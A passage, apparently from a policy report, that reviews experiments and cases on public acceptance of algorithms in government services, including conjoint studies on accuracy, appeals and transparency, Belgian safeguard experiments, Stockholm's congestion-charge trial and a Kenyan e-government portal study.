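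The favourable results are also weak evidence of how people would judge more intrusive systems. Participants liked both tools partly because neither makes decisions. Concern about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare rose from 44 per cent in 2022/23 to 59 per cent in 2024/25, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*. A panel on the Department for Work and Pensions' model for benefit advances would be a much harder test, and the department would first have to show participants how well the model works.

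### Time and cost of a panel

The Consult sessions took two and a half weeks, and the Magic Notes sessions took two. Nesta published each report within about two months of the last session. If assessing the tool and making the videos takes another month or two, which is a guess, a panel would take three to five months in total. An agency could run the panel during a pilot with little or no delay.

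If participants were split evenly between online and in-person sessions, their fees came to about £11,500 for Consult and £11,000 for Magic Notes. Facilitators, videos, recruitment and analysis must have cost much more, but Nesta does not give the size of its grant. Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes one programme in which the funder expected to give each project between $100,000 and $500,000. A grant in that range would mean each panel cost $50,000 to $250,000, including the one-off expense of developing the method. That is a lot for one council to spend on a panel about note-taking software, but if 100 councils had shared the cost of the Magic Notes panel, each would have paid at most $2,500.

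## Experiments on what changes public acceptance

Nesta's panels became more trusting over an afternoon, but without a control group nobody can tell what caused the change. Experiments can identify the cause because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads. The results so far are mixed on whether safeguards increase acceptance. People prefer the system with more safeguards when they compare two side by side, but promises of safeguards have made little difference when people hear about only one system.

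### How a conjoint experiment works

A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between invented options that differ in several features at once. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, showed people in Britain pairs of systems for processing permits and asked which they would rather see in use. A total of 2,143 people took part in December 2019. One sample choice concerned work visas:

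| Feature | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to government per application | £10 | £100 |
| Appeal | Possible | Possible |
| Who developed the algorithm | Home Office | University researchers |
| Share of the decision made by the algorithm | 100% | 100% |
| Correct decisions | 99% | 80% |
| Details of the algorithm | Available on request | Not public |

Most people would presumably pick Process 1, but a single choice doesn't show whether cost, accuracy or openness persuaded them. Researchers therefore draw the features at random for every pair and collect thousands of choices, nearly 9,800 for visas alone. Because the draws are random, the systems that are right 99 per cent of the time are on average no cheaper or more open than those that are right 80 per cent of the time. If people still choose them more often, accuracy must be the reason.

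In the visa task, people chose the most accurate systems 18 percentage points more often than the least accurate. The published figures imply rates of about 59 and 41 per cent, since people picked one system from each pair and so chose exactly half of all the systems. The next table gives some of the other effects, in percentage points. Half the participants judged parking permits that officials granted by location, with little discretion, and half judged permits granted according to need, with a lot of discretion.

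| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of decisions correct instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No details of the algorithm on request | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| An official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Human involvement had surprisingly little effect on support. The 3-point effect is only weakly significant, and the 1-point effect is indistinguishable from zero. For visas, removing the right of appeal reduced support about twice as much as giving humans a large share in the decision raised it. Horvath and colleagues also expected a human role to make people more forgiving of inaccurate, expensive or secretive systems, but found little evidence of this. These figures suggest that a human checker does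 only a little to make a bad system look acceptable to the public, which is the effect Ben Green worries about.

The wording may be partly responsible, since it is hard to picture an official making 75 per cent of one decision. The answers also depended on the question. When people chose between visa systems, a cost of £1,000 instead of £10 reduced a system's chance of being chosen more than twice as much as the lack of an appeal did. When they rated how fair each system was, the two lowered the rating equally. Some people evidently chose the cheaper system without thinking it fairer.

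### Whether people value a say in the design

The most direct test of participation comes from Germany. König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, ran two conjoint studies with more than 3,000 people in total. Participants made ten choices, each between two algorithms and a third option of having no algorithm. The algorithms predicted burglaries so that police could patrol the right areas, and in the second study some participants judged software that predicts skin cancer instead. Four features varied:

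- Stakeholders had no involvement, gave their opinion, or had to give their consent.
- Only the software company understood how the algorithm worked, the organisation using it also understood the general logic, or independent experts tested it thoroughly.
- The algorithm correctly predicted 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries. Some participants in the second study saw 85, 90 or 95 instead.
- It cost each household €6, €12 or €18 a year.

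Involving stakeholders made respondents more likely to choose an algorithm, but it made no clear difference whether the stakeholders only gave an opinion or had to consent. It also made no clear difference whether independent experts tested the algorithm or the police merely understood its general logic. Either kind of transparency mattered somewhat more than stakeholder involvement, and the share of burglaries the algorithm predicted mattered most.

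The statistical model expresses these preferences in a common unit. It gives each feature a value and adds the values up. If one algorithm's total exceeds another's by *d*, the share of people who prefer it, among those choosing between the two, is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*d*)

In the first study, people valued the police understanding the algorithm about as much as predicting 4.5 more burglaries per 100. If two algorithms were otherwise identical, about 66 per cent of people would choose the one the police understood. If the other algorithm predicted five more burglaries per 100, about 52 per cent would choose that one instead. In the second study, people valued transparency as much as about 4 percentage points of detection when the rates were low and more than 6 when they were high.

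König and colleagues conclude that people will trade away transparency and involvement for small gains in effectiveness, but this depends on what counts as small. An algorithm that predicts 15 burglaries instead of 10 predicts 50% more. Software that finds 91 of 100 skin cancers instead of 85 cuts the number missed from 15 to 9. People who would give up gains of this size for transparency arguably value it quite highly.

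A high detection rate also doesn't make a program accurate. One that marked every street as high-risk every day would predict every burglary but be useless. Participants saw no figures for false alarms, and they were thinking about being protected from burglars, not about living on a street that the software kept flagging by mistake. König and colleagues used one measure to keep the task manageable, and they expect people harmed by an algorithm to care more about transparency.

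The participants had little idea what a good detection rate would be. In the first study, half of them learned that human experts predict only 2.1 per cent of burglaries, and this did not change their choices. In the second, people who saw rates of 5 to 15 per cent were no more inclined to reject the algorithms than people who saw 85 to 95 per cent. An agency could therefore probably present almost any level of performance as good, which is a reason to have independent experts test the software even if the public doesn't ask for it. A veto for the people affected may also be worth having for its effect on the system, but this study gives no reason to expect it to make the system more popular than a consultation would.

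### Hearings, notices and explanations

American results look more favourable to procedural safeguards. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (Haim and Yogev, 2025), 1,213 adults each judged five proposals to use an algorithm in a government programme, with nine features varying at random. Participants found a proposal more acceptable if the agency would notify people, explain its decisions, offer a hearing and keep a human involved. The policy area mattered most to their judgements of fairness and acceptability, and accuracy to their judgements of efficiency.

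This conflicts less with the German study than it first appears to. None of the algorithms in that study came with an appeal or a hearing, so participants could not choose one. Horvath and colleagues did offer an appeal, and it was one of the features people valued most. Haim and Yogev had also expected stakeholder engagement to raise support, but they do not list it among the key components. People may care more about being able to challenge a decision on their own case than about whether someone like them sat on a board when the agency designed the software. This inference is weak, because the three studies asked different questions in different countries.

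If it is right, some of the most popular safeguards are also among the simplest. South Africa's agency refused grants by text message in 2020 without giving a reason, and applicants for Canadian visas shared refusal letters online to work out what they meant. Neither country would have needed a new institution to write better letters.

### Safeguards announced for a single system

Conjoint experiments probably overstate how much safeguards matter in practice, because they show respondents "appeal possible" next to "appeal not possible" and so draw attention to the difference. A citizen who reads about a new fraud-detection model in the newspaper sees no such comparison.

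Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest tested this more realistic situation in two Belgian experiments, reported in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*. All participants read about three federal projects that used AI to spot damaged roads, pick out tax returns for fraud checks and follow crowds at events through their phones. They also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy, data security and how the software reached its decisions. Some participants then read about safeguards. In one experiment, these included independent lawyers to supervise the projects, a requirement that the government be able to explain every decision, and limits on where the data came from. In the other, they included civil servants who would check every result, studies of possible discrimination, and a permanent log of who had looked at the data.

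The safeguards made little difference to how people judged the projects. Promises about fairness and data security may have had a small positive effect, but it was not robust. People's existing attitudes predicted their answers far better. Those worried about privacy trusted the projects less, supported them less and were less willing to give data. People who had reported discrimination also trusted and supported the projects less. One participant described losing benefits because a computer had swapped a date with their mother's. Reading that lawyers will supervise a project is unlikely to outweigh an experience like that.

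Kleizen and colleagues also interviewed officials and campaign groups. The officials thought they could earn trust by improving each project, while the groups tended to judge projects by what they knew of government AI in general, especially past scandals. An agency with a good system may therefore lose trust because of another agency's mistakes, as Amsterdam did after the childcare benefits scandal.

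The experiments tested only what happens when a government describes its own precautions, and people who distrust the government have no reason to believe the description. None of the safeguards gave a body outside government the power to stop a project, and the government had hired even the lawyers. An announcement from a claimants' organisation with a veto might have worked better.

Who runs the system seems to matter. For *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,198 Americans between November 2021 and January 2022. Each read about a plan to use AI in policing, with three details varied at random: whether the local sheriff or the FBI would use it, whether it would predict crime or look for misconduct by officers, and whether the agency admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

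People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 on a five-point scale. They were also a little more willing to pay taxes or share their data for the sheriff's use of it. About 35 per cent strongly opposed doing so for the sheriff, compared with 42 per cent for the FBI. But support was only slightly higher for the sheriff's plan, averaging 2.84 against 2.76 for the FBI's, and both averages leaned slightly towards opposition. The preference for the sheriff was large among Republicans and absent among strong Democrats, so it may reflect American politics as much as views of local government. San Diego's experience suggests that governments should not rely on a preference for local agencies. The city's own police ran the licence plate readers and lost support partly because people feared that federal immigration agents were using them.

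The agency's admission that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool properly had no detectable effect on support, trust or anything else that Schiff and colleagues measured. This is worrying, because such a lack is a good reason to delay deployment. If the public does not react even when the agency admits this, public opinion will not work as a review gate, and somebody has to check the agency's readiness deliberately.

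### What happens when people learn about the risks

People do react to being told about some risks of AI. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed the answers of 1,198 people in Britain who read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work. Others had AI doing routine tasks and listed the benefits. The rest listed the same benefits and added one risk: that the government would come to depend on the AI and lose its own expertise, that people could not fully challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

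When the description mentioned only benefits, trust in government was higher than with human officials, at 3.71 versus 3.21 on a scale from 1 to 7. But people also felt a greater loss of control over government decisions, by 0.36 points on a similar scale. When the description added a risk, trust fell below the level for human officials. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, whichever risk was described, and roughly two-thirds of the people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

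Wuttke and colleagues use "failure by success" to describe the danger that governments win approval for AI by making services faster, use more of it, and then lose approval as people learn what they have given up. The experiment is consistent with this but cannot show it happening, because it measured reactions within minutes of people seeing a single page, which they had to keep open for at least 30 seconds. Trust in the national government changed by half a point, and that change could easily have faded by the next day.

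These results do not show that officials should avoid mentioning risks, because no version of the text named a risk and then described a remedy. Participants who read that they could not properly challenge an AI's decision had good reason to trust the government less. A useful experiment for agencies would compare three announcements: one that does not mention a fault, one that admits it, and one that admits it and says what the agency has changed. The experiment could use real cases, since Amsterdam and the Department for Work and Pensions have both published results showing that their models treated some groups worse.

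Naming a risk had large effects in Britain, so it is odd that admitting a lack of expertise had none in the United States. One likely reason is that every American participant had already read that such tools may make errors and violate privacy, so the admission was not the only bad news they received. The admission also concerned the agency's resources, whereas the British texts were about what citizens themselves would lose.

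### Whether familiarity breeds acceptance

One argument for phased deployment is that people object to automated decisions because they are unused to them, and a gradual introduction gives them time to adjust. *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018) provides some early support for this. It found that people's preferences depended on whether they had previously come across computers making the kind of decision in question. Some attempts to imitate such exposure in a survey also made people more open to AI.

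In 2023, researchers ran a more demanding test on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. They hired American workers, surveyed them, and offered two kinds of further work, one paying $1 and the other $3. Workers learned, at random, that either an algorithm or a named staff member had assigned them to the $1 or the $3 job. Several days later, an employer that appeared unrelated asked them whether governments should use algorithms instead of people for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and approving visas. More than 1,500 workers completed this final survey.

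Having an algorithm as a boss did not change workers' answers to the questions about government, even among those the algorithm had turned down for the better-paid job. The workers had noticed the algorithm, because those who worked under it were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort.

Reading expert comments did change participants' views. Both jobs consisted of rating these comments, which the researchers randomly varied to be about the benefits of AI, its risks, or fashion. Compared with people who read about fashion, those who read about the benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read about the risks were 8 points less likely. Favourable comments also made sceptics more supportive. However, views on parole hardly changed, and opposition there had been among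 the strongest to begin with. Many of the people the OECD counted as lacking confidence in government AI were undecided, so information could plausibly change their views too.

### Why Stockholm was different

Stockholm's congestion charge is the best-known case of a trial that seems to have changed public opinion. From January to July 2006, the city charged drivers for crossing the inner-city boundary on weekdays, using cameras to identify the cars. Most residents opposed the charge in polls before the trial. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, the trial ended on schedule, and in September a narrow majority of the city's voters supported bringing the charge back. It became permanent in August 2007, and support continued to grow.

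The Stockholm trial had no control group, so it may not explain all of the change in opinion. The authorities had also added bus services, and some people may have accepted the charge because it looked likely to stay. Voters in most of the neighbouring municipalities that held their own referendums rejected the charge, although many of them had experienced the trial too. Still, the change of opinion in the city was large, while the Mechanical Turk workers' opinions did not change.

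The most important difference is probably that Stockholm's residents judged the policy they had tried, while the workers tried a hiring algorithm and then answered questions about parole and food stamps. A trial of an automated benefits system might well change what people think of that system without changing what they think of AI in government.

Stockholm's residents, including those who never paid, could also notice that there was less traffic when they crossed a street in the centre. The benefits of a fraud model appear mostly in the accounts of the department that uses it, while the burden falls on the honest people it flags. A pilot like Amsterdam's, with about 1,600 applications, would give almost nobody a reason to start supporting the model. The automated decisions in Trelleborg are a closer parallel to Stockholm, because recipients could notice that the money was approved faster.

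The charge also followed a simple rule. Drivers could find out the price in advance and avoid it by taking a bus, whereas an applicant may never learn that she has a risk score and has no similar way to avoid it. Stockholm's trial lasted a fixed seven months, after which residents voted. Some opponents may have tolerated the trial because they expected a chance to end the charge. Nobody has separated the effect of the promised vote from the effect of quieter streets, though the answer would help a government planning a pilot.

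### Trust and use can move in opposite directions

An experiment in Kenya shows why it matters which kind of acceptance researchers measure. *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya*, by Chen, Kombo and colleagues, studied My County Hub, an online portal for paying parking fees, permits and county taxes. The portal is not an automated decision system, since it makes no decisions about people, but it raises a similar question about whether a government can gain trust through its association with a partner.

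In early 2024, 11,290 people in and around Nairobi read that the portal came from their county government, from the telecommunications company Safaricom, or from both. Presenting it as a partnership did not raise trust in the county government, although the researchers had expected it to because people trusted Safaricom more. Compared with people who read only about the county, those who read only about Safaricom were more willing to use the portal and 5 percentage points more likely to ask for further information, but they trusted the county government less.

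The loss of trust was concentrated among the 1,804 people who had distrusted their county government from the start. Chen and colleagues suggest that these people saw the company as a substitute for that government. An agency that measured only portal use would have counted the Safaricom message as a success.

The sample limits the study's conclusions, because more than 90 per cent of the participants were under 35, 70 per cent were men, and they trusted government more than Kenyans do in other surveys. The Kenyan state also owns 35 per cent of Safaricom, so it is not a purely private company. The finding does not transfer easily to Britain, where Horvath and colleagues found that people were 5 points less likely to choose a visa system if a private company had developed the algorithm. Safaricom was also not reviewing the system, and a respected outsider who examines a system and publishes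 its faults might affect trust quite differently from one who builds it. But the study is a reason not to assume that naming a trusted organisation in the announcement will increase trust in a distrusted government.

### What the experiments leave out

No published experiment appears to have directly varied whether a system starts with a pilot. Such an experiment would be easy to run. One group could read that a system would start everywhere at once, a second that it would start with a pilot, and a third that it would start with a pilot that a board of claimants could end. By the formula used for Amsterdam's pilot, each group would need about 1,560 people to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 55 per cent. The total, about 4,700, is only slightly more than Schiff and colleagues surveyed.

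Such a survey, like almost all the experiments described here, would still mostly question people who are not being scored. A representative sample of adults contains few people who are claiming an emergency grant or waiting for a visa, and fewer whom software has wrongly flagged. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children’s Social Care* describes a conjoint experiment with the same weakness, which Bogiatzis-Gibbons designed for UK adults in general. Their views matter because they pay for the system and vote, but a parent under investigation has much more at stake. Researchers could recruit people affected by these systems through benefit offices or advice charities. Nesta has done something similar on a small scale by including people who receive social care.

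Stated support also predicts resistance poorly. If support for a benefits model rose from 55 to 60 per cent among 100,000 claimants, 40,000 would still not support it, and one claimant with a lawyer is enough to bring a lawsuit. In Kungsbacka, 12 social workers resigned, which emptied most of an office. People who sue, resign or protest tend to have unusually strong views or unusually bad experiences, which average support doesn't show.

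A government could instead run an experiment during a real rollout and measure behaviour. Suppose a benefits agency plans to introduce the same software in 40 offices. It could randomly choose 20 to start with a shadow run, whose results local claimants would examine, while the other 20 used the software immediately. The agency would then compare complaints, appeals and staff departures. To avoid confusing fewer mistakes with greater acceptance, it should compare people with the same experience, such as honest claimants whom the software flagged and an official later cleared. Lawsuits are too rare for this comparison, and a single one can affect every office, so evidence about them has to come from the histories of actual systems.
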